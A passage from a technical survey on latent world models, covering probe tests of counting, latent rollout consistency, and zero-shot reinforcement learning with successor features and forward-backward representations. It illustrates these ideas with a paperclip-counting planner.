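$$g(\hat z_H) - U_H = \big[g(z_H) - U_H\big] + \big[g(\hat z_H) - g(z_H)\big]$$

where $U_H$ is the utility that would actually result. An ordinary probe test measures only the first bracket. The second can be large even when the first is zero, for example if the encoder registers each clip in the bin but the transition function loses track of them as the conveyor moves.

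Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, define a standard that covers both parts. Let $s$ be the true state of the environment, $T(s,a)$ the state that follows action $a$, and $e(s)$ the latent state that the encoder produces when the true state is $s$. They call a model faithful if

$$\mathrm{pred}(e(s), a) = e(T(s,a)) \quad \text{for every } s \text{ and } a$$

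and if no two true states share a latent state. The first condition means that predicting the result of an action gives the same latent state as carrying out the action and encoding what follows. The second rules out aliasing, so every quantity that the true state determines is present.

To test the first condition, they measure latent rollout consistency, or LRC. They give the model the start of a recorded episode and the actions that followed, and let it predict $H$ steps ahead without seeing any more observations. They then compare its prediction with the latent state that the encoder produces from the actual recording:

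$$\mathrm{LRC}(H) = 1 - \frac{\sum \lVert z_H - \hat z_H \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert z_H - \bar z_H \rVert^2}$$

The sums run over episodes, and $\bar z_H$ is the average latent state at step $H$. A perfect model scores 100%, one that always predicts $\bar z_H$ scores zero, and one that does worse than that scores below zero.

The study covers three world models. DreamerV3 learns by reconstructing images and predicting rewards, TD-MPC2 uses rewards but doesn't reconstruct images, and LeWM (LeWorldModel, by Maes and colleagues) does neither. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider trained each one on three simulated tasks: swinging a pendulum upright (Pendulum), doing the same with a pole on a moving cart (CartPole), and bringing the tip of a two-jointed arm to a target (Reacher). The true state of each task consists of three to six numbers. Some models received those numbers, and others received only images.

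The researchers then froze the models and trained small neural networks, called probes, to estimate each position and velocity from the latent state. They tested the probes on episodes of random actions that covered a wide range of states, and expressed each error as a percentage of the error of a probe trained on shuffled targets. Position errors were between 0 and 7% in most conditions. Velocity errors ranged from 3 to 22% and were much larger for models trained on images.

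Predictions were far worse than you would expect from these scores. On CartPole, predictions from images diverged from the true trajectory within 30 steps, less than a second of simulated time. The next table gives the LRC ten steps ahead on this task, followed by the velocity error, both in percent. In two of the image conditions, the encoder also received the true velocities.

| Input | DreamerV3 | TD-MPC2 | LeWM |
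|---|---|---|---|
| True state | 95.2 / 2.3 | 97.4 / 1.2 | 100.0 / 0.7 |
| Several images | 63.8 / 9.5 | 29.6 / 11.5 | 96.7 / 10.2 |
| Several images and velocities | 37.9 / 8.1 | 80.8 / 1.9 | 99.6 / 1.3 |
| One image | not tested | 27.7 / 130.6 | 79.4 / 130.4 |
| One image and velocities | not tested | 79.5 / 1.8 | 99.3 / 1.3 |

When the input was a single image, which doesn't show how fast the cart is moving, the velocity probes did worse than the shuffled control. Supplying the velocities made them readable from the latent state and improved the predictions of TD-MPC2 and LeWM. It didn't help DreamerV3, perhaps because DreamerV3 receives the velocities when it encodes an image but not when it predicts ahead.

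With several images, TD-MPC2 and LeWM had similar velocity errors but very different LRC scores (29.6% and 96.7%). Judged by the probe results alone, the two models would have seemed about equally good.

High reward didn't require good predictions either. The TD-MPC2 version that received one image and the velocities had an LRC of only 5% thirty steps ahead, but it earned a reward of 865, close to the 878 of the version that received the true state. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest that TD-MPC2's policy and value networks may make up for errors in the predicted states. That would help with the task those networks were trained on, but not with a new goal.

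LeWM has no policy, so it depends on planning. For these tests, the researchers replaced its usual latent distance with a score much like a paperclip counter. A frozen network estimated the physical state from each predicted latent state, and the planner compared that estimate with the goal. This earned more reward than latent distance did, but with images as input, LeWM earned only 151 on CartPole, compared with 757 when it received the true state. Its high LRC ten steps ahead wasn't enough to plan the whole swing.

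Another experiment resembles the example of encrypted latent states. Instead of images, the models received the five true state variables of CartPole after up to three layers of invertible scrambling, which removed no information. LeWM solved the task only with no scrambling or one layer. With more layers, training failed to recover the information in a usable form. The probe's position error was about 0.5% of the control's with one layer and more than 1.5% with two.

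LRC has limits too. When Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider planned with the true CartPole simulator and added noise to its transitions, reward and LRC fell together, though probes still recovered the current state perfectly. When they instead added noise to the encoder and left the transitions exact, reward could stay high even as LRC collapsed.

A high LRC also does not show that a model predicts any particular quantity. If the clip count accounts for 1% of the variance in the latent state, a model that predicts everything else perfectly but always predicts the average count has an LRC of 99%. A better test for the paperclip planner would apply the clip readout to predicted states and compare the results with the true counts. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider chose simple tasks without randomness and offer their results as counterexamples, so other world models may do better.

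### Counting objects in images

Much of the evidence on counting comes from image encoders and vision-language models, but *Why and How Auxiliary Tasks Improve JEPA Representations* (2025) reports a direct test of a latent-prediction world model, using images with zero to eight objects. When the model was trained only to predict its next latent state, the latent states of all the images formed a single cluster. When the researchers added a second training target, a reward of 1 for one particular number of objects and 0 for any other, the latent states formed nine clusters, one for each number. This happened because images with different counts lead to different later rewards under some sequence of actions. When a random target replaced the reward, the latent states differed from image to image but weren't organised by count.

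Some world models limit how many objects they can represent separately. *Causal-JEPA* (2026) divides a scene into objects and gives each one its own part of the latent state, called a slot. It uses seven slots on one set of videos. With only seven slots, a heap of 40 clips could not have one slot per clip, so any count would have to come from details stored within shared slots.

Researchers can compare a probe with a vision-language model's own answer. *The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues, 2026) tested four of these models on artificial images of one to nine separate objects. The models' own answers were between 24% and 92% accurate, depending on the model and the images. Averaged over the models, several kinds of probe scored above 80% on F1, a measure of how well a classifier does across all the possible answers. Those probes were nearly perfect for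 the best model.

A probe that computed one weighted sum and rounded it to a whole number did poorly, especially in later layers, but a probe that computed a separate weighted sum for each number from one to nine and chose the number with the highest sum did well. Both are linear, so calling a count linearly readable doesn't specify which kind of readout a planner would need. The second kind could still provide a utility estimate if the planner converted the nine sums into probabilities and averaged the numbers, weighted by those probabilities.

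*NumerosityVLM* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) extended the range to 100 objects and tested seven models with multiple-choice questions. The four best averaged 95% accuracy for one to four objects, 86% for five to 20, and 52% for 20 to 100. Above 50 objects, all the models tended to underestimate the number. Weighted-sum probes found information about number early in the image encoder, and by its last layer this information was present in both weak and strong models. The two groups diverged in the language part of the model.

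However, the images contained only twelve different counts, and the larger ones were far apart (29, 46, 74 and 100). A probe that can distinguish 46 objects from 74 might not distinguish a bin of 40 clips from a bin of 41. When a planner is choosing between plans that differ by a few clips, distinguishing close counts matters more than accuracy on widely spaced ones.

Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, trained a small model to count the black stones in pictures of Go boards with at most 49 black stones each. The model also learned to count up to 99 characters in text, so it had the words for larger numbers. Its answers about pictures were all correct within the training range, but its accuracy fell to zero from 50 stones on. Many of its wrong answers were 49, a small number such as 5 or 6, or blank.

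Pang and colleagues then trained a linear probe to decide, for each square patch of the picture, whether it held a black stone, and added up the results:

$$N = \sum_{i=1}^{L} f(z_i)$$

Here $z_i$ is the encoder's output for patch $i$, $f$ returns 1 for a stone and 0 otherwise, and $L$ is the number of patches. The probe trained on at most 49 stones but gave the right total for up to 120. On boards with up to 20 black stones, the same method applied to Qwen3-VL-32B, a much larger model, was off by less than 0.1 stones on average. The model's own accuracy dropped sharply above five stones and was close to zero by 15.

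This is strong evidence that the encoder kept each stone, but the experimenters supplied the addition that produced the total. They had also sized the stones to match the patches, so the probe never had to separate two stones in one patch. The readout extended past 49 because it learned to recognise a single stone and applied the same rule everywhere. A probe that maps one summary vector straight to a total has no such rule. Summing a detector's outputs is therefore a promising way to count paperclips when a world model keeps a separate vector for each part of the image. This design won't work with a model like LeWM, which has only 192 numbers for the whole scene.

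*CountVideoBench* (2026) attributes counting failures more to the encoder. It notes that video-language models use encoders trained on captioned images, which provide almost no information about exact numbers. Part of the disagreement comes from the tests. In one failure it describes, CLIP, a widely used encoder, does not match an image to the words "a photo of N objects". That test requires a link between the image and the number word, while a trained probe needs only some difference between the encodings of images with different counts.

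### Counting events over time

No single image shows how many clips have fallen into the sealed box, so the planner has to add up events, as a model must when it counts repetitions in the exercise videos of *RepProbe*. Khoshnoodi and Bargal compared each model's answer with that of a linear probe on the state from which the model produces its first word. The average errors, in repetitions, were as follows.

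| | 1–6 repetitions | 7–13 | 14–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Reason2, answer | 1.91 | 3.20 | 6.35 |
| Cosmos-Reason2, probe | 1.62 | 2.99 | 2.75 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, answer | 2.45 | 6.97 | 13.43 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, probe | 2.27 | 3.23 | 3.54 |

The probe's advantage was small for low counts and large for high ones, where the models' answers clustered around a few numbers. But the probe was still off by about three repetitions. ESCounts, a network trained for counting, came within one repetition on 66% of the exercise videos with 14 or more repetitions. The Cosmos-Reason2 probe reached 46% on a version of the test with the same number of videos for each count.

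On the artificial clips, which showed changes such as a disc flashing at regular intervals, the probes had much smaller errors, averaging about 0.6 repetitions even for the highest counts. The models received 16 frames from each clip, so when there were 17 or more flashes, the probe cannot have relied on a separate view of each one. It may have inferred the number from the regular timing, which it could not do for paperclips that drop into the box at irregular intervals.

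On real videos with 20 repetitions, Cosmos-Reason2's average error also fell from 14.0 to 4.6 when it received eight frames per repetition instead of one. Even with eight frames, it made larger errors at 20 repetitions than at five. A camera that records too few frames of the gate could therefore lose part of the count before any latent state exists, and recording more frames would not remove all of the difficulty.

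### From a successful probe to a planner's score

A probe can recover a quantity that the model never uses. To test whether the vision-language models used the information, El-Shangiti and colleagues changed the activations of one of them, InternVL2-1B, along the direction the probe associated with the correct number. On one set of images, this raised its accuracy from about 27% to 46%. Random changes of the same size did not help, and large ones lowered accuracy. The direction therefore affects the model's answers. However, the researchers needed to know the correct number to choose the direction, so the gain doesn't show that the model could have corrected itself.

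They also found that probes trained on the correct number and probes trained on the model's answer relied on largely different directions in the activations. The correct number became readable in earlier layers than the model's answer. This fits the idea that the model represents the correct number but bases its answer on something else.

Pang and colleagues tested more directly whether a model uses the features a probe can read. On boards within the training range, they masked the activations of one to five patches that their probe had identified as black stones. The model's answer fell by exactly the number of masked stones, so the model was using those features. Above 49 stones, the same features were still readable, but the model's answers were wrong. A model can therefore use a quantity in one range but not in another.

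The model could still compare some of the larger quantities that it could not name. When Pang and colleagues asked it whether a picture and a list of characters contained the same number of items, it did much better than chance for part of the range from 50 to 99, but fell to chance above that. Comparing quantities would be enough for a planner that only has to rank two plans.

If a vision-language model fails to report the number of paperclips, its latent state may still contain that number, and an engineer may be able to train a readout that is more accurate than the model's own answer. If a paperclip planner scores imagined futures with that readout, its choices depend on the readout by construction. A probe that isn't connected to the score, such as the cube-stacking robot's hand-position readout, doesn't affect the planner's choices.

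### Why a heap of clips is harder than a row of dots

Crowding alone had little effect in the tests by Fu and colleagues. The four best models reached 77.7% accuracy when the objects were confined to a small area and 77.8% when they were spread out. Accuracy rose slightly when the total area of the objects was held constant instead of increasing with their number, so the models were not just measuring how much of the picture was covered. But the objects were always at least five pixels apart, unlike paperclips in a bin, which lie on top of each other.

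Objects are harder to count when they overlap or are far away. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) reports slightly higher probe accuracy for traffic barrels standing in a neat row than for pedestrians, who can block each other from view. Probes also recovered small counts less well at longer distances. *Counting Through Occlusion* (2025) notes that hidden objects commonly cause undercounting. Its counter, designed to allow for partly hidden objects, had a 17% lower average error on photographs of crowds than an earlier counter. In the dense scenes of *VisualOverload* (2025), vision-language models were generally accurate for low numbers but made much larger errors as the true number rose, and some refused to answer because there were too many objects.

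These studies of vision-language models mostly cover small or medium-sized open models, so they don't establish a limit on what the strongest systems can do. A better readout might recognise a partly visible clip from one exposed end, but it can't recover a completely covered clip if the latent state contains no record of the clip landing.

The evidence suggests that a readout could plausibly count a few separate clips on a conveyor, especially if the world model keeps a vector for each part of the image. Existing probe results don't show that a readout would be precise enough for a planner when the clips are in a heap of 40. For clips in the box, the only evidence is weaker and comes from counting repeated actions. An engineer could test all three cases by recording the factory with known numbers of clips, varying the lighting and the amount of scrap, then training the readout on some recordings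 and testing it on the rest.

The test recordings should include more clips than any recording used to train the readout, because a planner maximising paperclips will compare futures with more clips than the factory has ever held. If the readout levels off at 50, it will give 60 clips and 80 the same score. The engineer would also need to test the readout on latent states predicted as far ahead as the planner looks, since the readout can correctly count the clips now in the bin even if the model can't predict where the next twelve will land.

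## Goals outside the span of the learned features

A planner that imagines futures can apply any readout to the latent states it predicts, including one that multiplies two entries together. Another kind of agent works out good behaviour for a family of goals in advance and does not imagine futures when it acts. It can represent a goal only as a weighted sum of features it has already learned. This restriction lets us calculate exactly what the agent pursues when its goal is not such a sum, and how much it loses.

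In zero-shot reinforcement learning, as Touati, Rapin and Ollivier define it in *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (2023), an agent first learns from recordings without rewards. It then receives a reward function, either as a formula or as a fairly small set of states labeled with rewards, and must act well immediately, with no further learning or planning.

### Successor features

Let $\phi(s)$ be a list of $d$ features of the state $s$, such as the entries of a latent state, and take a reward that is a weighted sum of them, $r(s) = \phi(s)^\top w$. The successor features of a policy $\pi$ are the expected future totals of each feature if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows $\pi$ from then on:

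$$\psi^\pi(s,a) = E\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t \phi(s_{t+1}) \,\Big|\, s, a, \pi\Big]$$

As before, $\gamma$ discounts later steps. The total of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the totals, so the expected total reward is

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \psi^\pi(s,a)^\top w$$

Suppose one feature counts the clips that drop into the bin at each step and another measures the electricity used. One policy has expected totals of 40 clips and 10 units of electricity, and a second has 30 clips and 3 units. With weights of 1 and −2, the first policy is worth 20 and the second 24. If electricity becomes free, the weights change to 1 and 0, the policies are worth 40 and 30, and the agent can switch to the first without simulating anything.

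*Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2016) combines these totals with a rule called generalised policy improvement. The agent stores several policies, evaluates each action under all of them, and takes the action with the highest value. The resulting policy does at least as well on the new task as any of the stored ones. Later systems replace the stored policies with a network that represents a continuous family of them. They draw random weights $z$ and train a policy $\pi_z$ to maximise the reward $\phi(s)^\top z$.

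When a new reward $r$ arrives, the agent looks for the weights that reproduce it best, by least squares:

$$z_r = \arg\min_z E\big[(r(s) - \phi(s)^\top z)^2\big] = E\big[\phi\phi^\top\big]^{-1} E\big[\phi\, r\big]$$

The averages run over recorded states. The agent then follows $\pi_{z_r}$, the best policy for the fitted reward $\hat r(s) = \phi(s)^\top z_r$. If $r$ lies in the feature span, the set of rewards that are weighted sums of the features, then $\hat r = r$ and this policy is also the best one for $r$. Otherwise, the leftover part $r - \hat r$ has no effect on the agent's behaviour.

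The span depends on where the features come from. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2019) uses the rewards of the training tasks as features. An agent trained on rewards for stamps and for staples could pursue any weighted sum of the two rewards, but it could pursue paperclips only if the paperclip reward were such a sum.

### Forward-backward representations

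Forward-backward representations learn the features and the totals together. They start from the successor measure $M^\pi(s,a,s')$, the expected discounted time that the agent will spend in each future state $s'$. Multiplying these times by the rewards and adding them up gives the value of an action. The method approximates the whole table of times by a product of two learned vectors:

$$M^{\pi_z}(s,a,s') \approx F(s,a,z)^\top B(s')\,\rho(s')$$

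Here $\rho(s')$ is the frequency of $s'$ in the recordings. The forward vector $F$ describes where the agent will go, and the backward vector $B$ describes each state as a destination. Substituting the product into the sum over rewards gives

$$Q(s,a) \approx F(s,a,z)^\top \sum_{s'} \rho(s') B(s')\, r(s') = F(s,a,z)^\top z_r, \qquad z_r = E[B(s)\, r(s)]$$

Each policy $\pi_z$ takes the action with the largest $F(s,a,z)^\top z$. To pursue a new reward $r$, the agent sets $z$ to the average of $B(s)\,r(s)$ over sampled states and follows $\pi_z$.

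This looks as if it avoids fitting the reward to features, but a fit is built in. Touati and colleagues show that if the product is exact, $F$ consists of the successor features of $E[BB^\top]^{-1}B(s)$. The reward that $\pi_{z_r}$ maximises is then

$$\hat r(s) = B(s)^\top E\big[BB^\top\big]^{-1} E\big[B\, r\big]$$

which is the least-squares fit of $r$ to the features in $B$. Any part of the goal whose average product with every feature in $B$ is zero leaves $z_r$ unchanged, so the agent behaves as though that part did not exist.

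### A broad goal that disappears and a narrow one that survives

Suppose the wire-bending machine can take thick or thin wire and a large or small die (the part that shapes the clip). The four combinations are equally common in the recordings. The agent has three features: a constant, one feature for the wire's thickness, and one for the die's size.

| | Thick wire, large die | Thick wire, small die | Thin wire, large die | Thin wire, small die |
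|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wire | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Die | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Goal: any good clip | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Fitted reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Goal: heavy clips only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fitted reward | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | −1/4 |

The machine makes a good clip when the wire matches the die and jams when it doesn't. The first goal assigns 1 to a good clip and −1 to a jam. Its average product with each of the three features is zero, so all three weights are zero and the agent is indifferent between the four combinations of wire and die. If the agent chooses at random, it jams the machine half the time.

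Yet the product of the wire and die features gives this goal exactly, just as the product of two latent entries showed whether the sealed box held clips. A planner whose readout can multiply the features would never jam the machine. The zero-shot agent cannot use this product because it has stored only each feature's total. A shift that makes one thick clip and one thin clip totals zero for both wire and die. So does a shift that jams twice, first by trying thick wire in the small die and then thin wire in the large one.

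The second goal rewards only heavy clips, which need thick wire and the large die. Its average product with each feature is 1/4, so the fitted reward in the last row is the sum of the features, each multiplied by 1/4. The fitted reward is off by 1/4 in every state, but it is still highest for heavy clips. An agent that can choose any of the four combinations therefore makes heavy clips and loses no reward. The same holds for each of the other goals that reward a single combination.

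Narrowness alone does not make a goal unreachable, since the three features can express most of the narrow goal but none of the broad one. They can express everything about a reward except the pattern (1, −1, −1, 1). The broad goal consists entirely of this pattern, which accounts for only a quarter of the narrow goal's squared size.

Fitted rewards that rank the best state first may still lead the agent to choose badly. Suppose customers pay 3 for a heavy clip, 2 for a light one and nothing for a jam. The fitted rewards are 7/4, 5/4, 5/4 and 3/4, in the order of the table. The agent makes heavy clips while there is thick wire. Once only thin wire is left, it chooses the large die over the small one and jams the machine every time.

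### Can one representation cover every reward?

In *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues (2025) contrast successor features, which depend on a feature list chosen in advance, with forward-backward representations, which they say can in theory represent any reward function. This claim rests on a theorem that Bagatella, Rupf and colleagues (2026) restate in *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities*. Under the theorem, the policy $\pi_{z_r}$ is optimal for any bounded reward if the product of $F$ and $B$ is exact for every $z$ and each policy maximises $F^\top z$.

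Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026), in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, prove that when states and actions are finite, an exact product needs the number of features, $d$, to be at least the number of state-action pairs. The successor measure has one row for each pair, and no row is a weighted sum of the others, while a product through $d$ features can have at most $d$ independent rows. If the factory had thirty on-off switches and three actions, it would have over a billion states and need more than three billion features. Touati and colleagues note that the required number is infinite in continuous spaces, and that with any finite number the policies are guaranteed to be optimal only for rewards in the span of $B$.

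Zheng and colleagues prove that with fewer features than the theorem requires, some rewards lead to arbitrarily large errors in the predicted values. For example, multiplying the matching goal's rewards by a thousand leaves the fitted reward at zero but increases the loss a thousandfold.

Di Ventura and colleagues calculated the sources of error in a small grid world with 104 states. Their successor features divided the grid into blocks, and using more and smaller blocks eventually removed the error in fitting the reward. But this made the successor features harder to learn for methods that had to generalise across tasks. The forward-backward method had no separate reward-fitting error, and its main error, from the imperfect product of $F$ and $B$, shrank as the number of features grew. The total errors of the methods were of similar size. In a finite representation, the forward-backward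 method's advantage over successor features is therefore smaller than the theorem suggests, because what the features miss appears as a different kind of error.

Zheng and colleagues also found that training may not reach the best available product. The policies depend on $F$, and $F$ has to predict the results of those policies, so a change in either changes the target for the other. They propose learning $F$ and $B$ for the single policy that produced the recordings, then improving on that policy once for each new reward. In small test problems, this method came about 100,000 times closer to the correct representation, and across ten simulated control domains it raised average performance by 24%. However, one step of improvement may not reach the best policy, even for a reward inside the span.

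Some goals cannot be expressed as rewards on states. For example, a planner might have to choose at random between the main spool and the spare, using each equally often. Any reward for using the spools either makes it best to always use the same one or makes the choice irrelevant. Bagatella and colleagues prove that an ordinary forward-backward agent can fail to achieve goals of this type. Their version also trains policies that act partly at random, and searches among them once the goal is known.

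### How much value a misfit can cost

A poor fit does not always lead to poor behaviour, as the heavy-clip goal showed. Tu, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models*, give a bound that reflects this. ("Behavioral foundation models" is a common name for zero-shot agents.) Let $\pi_r$ be the best policy for the true reward and $\pi_{\hat r}$ the best policy for the fitted one. The value lost by following $\pi_{\hat r}$ is at most

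$$\big\lVert M^{\pi_{\hat r}} - M^{\pi_r} \big\rVert_1 \cdot \max_s |\hat r(s) - r(s)|$$

The first factor is the sum of the differences in the time the two policies spend in each state, computed for the starting state where that sum is largest. The second is the largest error in the fitted reward.

The proof starts from the fact that $\pi_{\hat r}$ does at least as well as $\pi_r$ on the fitted reward. If $\pi_{\hat r}$ does worse on the true reward, the whole loss must come from the gap between the two rewards, and only in states that one policy visits more often than the other. The loss is therefore zero if the fit is exact or if both policies visit every state equally often.

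The total discounted time is $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the first factor is at most $2/(1-\gamma)$. Di Ventura and colleagues use the same constant in a bound that also includes the error in the learned successor features. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward error of 0.1 could reduce value by up to 20 units.

For a single decision the constant is 2, so an agent planning for the heavy-clip goal, which has an error of 1/4, can lose up to half a clip. Suppose one plan leads to thick wire and the large die half the time, and to thin wire and the small die otherwise. A second plan always leads to thick wire and the small die. Both plans have a fitted value of 1/4, so the agent may choose the second. It would then lose the full half clip, because the first plan yields half a heavy clip on average and the second yields none.

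### Why least squares overlooks rare successes

Least squares minimises the average squared error over the recordings. It doesn't minimise the largest error or account for how the policy will behave. If high rewards are rare, the fit can get them badly wrong with little effect on the average.

Suppose the agent has a constant feature and a feature $x$ for the conveyor's direction, which is 1 for forward, 0 for stopped and −1 for reverse. Running the conveyor forward delivers one clip, and running it in reverse shakes five stuck clips loose. The conveyor ran in reverse in only 1% of the recordings, and the rest were split equally between stopped and forward.

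| | Stopped | Forward | Reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Fit to these recordings | 0.22 | 0.89 | −0.45 |
| Fit if all three are equally common | 2 | 0 | 4 |

The first fit ranks reverse last, so the agent avoids the best action, while the second ranks it first. The features and the goal are the same in both cases, so the agent's behaviour depends on how often the recordings show each state. If the goal lies inside the span and the recordings cover enough different states, the fit is exact and doesn't depend on these frequencies.

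The second fit also shows that suitable weights existed all along. Tu and colleagues look for such weights with a method called Beyond Least Squares, or BLS. It divides the sampled states into a high-reward group $G$ and a low-reward group $N$, and starting from the least-squares weights it reduces

$$\log \sum_{s \in G} e^{-\phi(s)^\top z} + \log \sum_{s \in N} e^{\phi(s)^\top z}$$

The first term raises the lowest fitted rewards in $G$, and the second lowers the highest ones in $N$. A penalty keeps the result close to the least-squares fit. In the conveyor example, this pushes the weight on $x$ towards negative values, which favours reverse. The adjustment takes about a second and leaves the features and policies unchanged.

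Tu and colleagues tested it on nine simulated navigation and manipulation tasks with five kinds of features. The agent saw either images or the simulator's physical readings. The table gives average success rates in percent, with the least squares result first and the BLS result second.

| Features | What training tries to capture | Physical readings | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplacian | Quantities that change slowly | 13.0 → 18.0 | 24.5 → 30.3 |
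| ICVF | Outcomes of different intentions | 25.8 → 28.3 | 23.2 → 23.3 |
| HILP | Number of steps between states | 31.1 → 39.1 | 33.4 → 39.4 |
| Forward-backward | Future states under many policies | 40.8 → 44.8 | 37.5 → 39.1 |
| TD-JEPA | The model's own future features | 32.6 → 45.3 | 35.7 → 39.8 |

Individual results varied widely around the averages. With HILP features and physical readings, success at moving two cubes rose from 2.8% to 25.6%. With forward-backward features, success in one large maze fell from 51.5% to 45.7%. BLS also improved performance on 18 of 20 control tasks and 42 of 45 humanoid tasks in which most states earn some reward, though the gains were generally smaller.

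On one maze task with HILP features, the success rate of least squares fell from 74.3% with 50 features to 9.2% with 500, using the same number of reward samples. The success rate of BLS stayed between 79% and 88% from 25 to 1,000 features. Many of the least-squares failures were therefore due to the choice of weights, because the features allowed much better behaviour.

BLS cannot supply a missing feature. On the matching goal, the good-clip states have wire and die features of (1, 1) and (−1, −1), so any weights that raise the reward for one state lower it for the other. The formula above is smallest when both weights are zero, which is also the least-squares solution. Tu and colleagues also describe the link between ranking rewards correctly and behaving well as an empirical observation, without a guarantee.

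### What prediction training does to the span

A zero-shot agent could use the features a world model has already learned. Touati and colleagues compared ten ways of learning features for such agents. Reconstruction and next-state prediction gave inconsistent results, while Laplacian features did well. Forward-backward representations did best. With good recordings, they reached 85% of the performance of agents trained on each task's own reward.

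Jajoo, Sikchi and colleagues (2026), in *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline for Behavioral Foundation Models*, identify one reason latent prediction can perform poorly. They trained an encoder to predict its own features several steps ahead, with the usual stop-gradient and a slowly updated target to prevent collapse. As training continued, the feature vectors of randomly chosen states pointed in increasingly similar directions, although the features did not collapse to a constant. They conclude that this shrinks the set of rewards for which the agent can learn good policies.

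The span loses a dimension only when one feature becomes an exact weighted sum of the others, but a feature that is nearly such a sum can make the reward sensitive to small errors. For example, if two states have features (1, 0.001) and (1, −0.001), giving them rewards of 1 and −1 takes a weight of 1,000 on the second feature. An error of 0.0005 in that feature then changes the reward by 0.5.

Their remedy scales every feature vector to the same length and adds a penalty to the training objective:

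$$\big\lVert E[\phi\phi^\top] - I \big\rVert_F^2$$

The identity matrix $I$ has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The penalty is the sum of squared differences between the two matrices, so it is smallest when all the features have the same average size and the average product of any two is zero. Even a small weight on this penalty stopped the rise in similarity and significantly improved the agents' returns.

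On 16 simulated control tasks with 512 features, the resulting agents averaged a return of 586, compared with 576 for forward-backward representations, 580 for another method based on successor measures, and 170 for features from an untrained network. Results on single tasks varied more. On a task that required a walking robot to do flips, the new method scored 493, compared with 977 for forward-backward representations. The new method was competitive on 45 humanoid tasks, and it beat the other methods on five of six tasks where the recordings covered only a narrow range of behaviour. Jajoo and colleagues attribute this last result to the training objective, which doesn't require evaluating actions that are absent from the recordings.

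They also prove that the agent's loss shrinks as the training error does, if the recordings cover the relevant states well enough. But the proof assumes that the reward is already a weighted sum of the features. Like other safeguards against collapse, the penalty doesn't ensure that any feature concerns paperclips.

### The best features depend on the goals that designers expect

With room for only $d$ features, the designer has to decide which goals matter most. *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly* (Ollivier, 2025) bases this decision on an average over possible rewards. The agent summarises each reward by a short vector $z$, so many different rewards share the same $z$ and therefore the same policy. The best policy for those rewards maximises their average, weighted by how likely each reward is.

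Least squares is the right choice if the reward in each state is random and independent of the reward in every other state, an assumption Ollivier calls white noise. The average of all the rewards that share $z$ is then exactly $\phi(s)^\top z$. Designers may know more than this about which goals are likely. In the wire-and-die example, the goal of making good clips and the goal of causing jams both produce weights of zero. If nine in ten goals with zero weights reward good clips and the rest reward jams, their average reward is 0.8 when the wire matches the die and −0.8 when it doesn't. The best policy for $z = 0$ is then to match the wire to the die, which is optimal for making good clips but the worst possible policy for causing jams.

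The choice of features changes even more. If every task is to reach one particular state, a single feature with a different value in every state can be enough, because its value identifies the target. Now suppose rewards across all states are drawn randomly from a bell curve, and the agent can reach any state and stay there. If the agent may keep only one feature and cares almost as much about the distant future as about the present, the best feature is zero in all but two states. The agent compares the rewards in those two states and goes to the better one.

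An agent like this would ignore almost every goal it could receive, yet it performs best on average under the stated assumptions. Ollivier takes such narrow features as a sign that the assumed rewards don't resemble realistic tasks, and suggests training on a mixture of several kinds of reward.

A companion paper, Ollivier's *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?* (2025), finds that the same features are best for three kinds of task if the agent has to stay close to a reference policy, such as the behaviour in its recordings. The tasks are to reach a random state, to maximise random rewards in every state, or to collect a few rewards at scattered states. The best features are the reward functions for which the choice of action makes the most difference, relative to the size of the reward. The factory lamp would get no feature, because nothing the agent does affects its colour. In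 deterministic environments, an agent that looks far ahead should first keep broad differences between distant states. It would distinguish an empty bin from a full one before it distinguished 40 clips from 41. These results are approximate, and Ollivier gives no algorithm for learning the features.

Both analyses concern agents that compute $z$ as a linear function of the reward. Ollivier also describes a way to relax this by computing $z$ in two stages:

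$$z_1 = E[r(s)\,\phi_1(s)], \qquad z_2 = E[r(s)\,\phi_2(s, z_1)]$$

The second set of features can depend on the result of the first. For example, if the constant, wire and die features all give zero, the second stage could add their product and show that the goal is to match the wire to the die. The designers would still have to train that second set and its policies before the goal arrived.

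## What search does with an inaccurate readout

A zero-shot agent ignores any part of a goal that its features cannot express. A planner with a readout can face a different problem, in which the latent state contains the goal but the readout estimates it with some error. Even a readout that is usually within three clips of the truth can mislead the planner, which uses it to score thousands of imagined futures and acts on the one with the highest score. That future is more likely than most to be one that the readout overrates.

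### A sharper readout with little effect on planning

One response is to make the goal easier to read. Hara and Suzuki tried this on their cube-stacking task, where a linear readout from LeWorldModel could not locate the robot's hand to within the required 2 cm. Three frozen image encoders also missed this threshold, with median errors of 3.1, 2.1 and 4.0 cm.

They added an auxiliary loss, an extra term in the training objective. For a single quantity, such as the hand's position $p_t$, the objective becomes

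$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{wm}} + \frac{\lambda}{d}\Big(\operatorname{avg}_t \lVert W z_t - p_t\rVert^2 + \operatorname{avg}_t \lVert W\hat z_t - p_t\rVert^2\Big)$$

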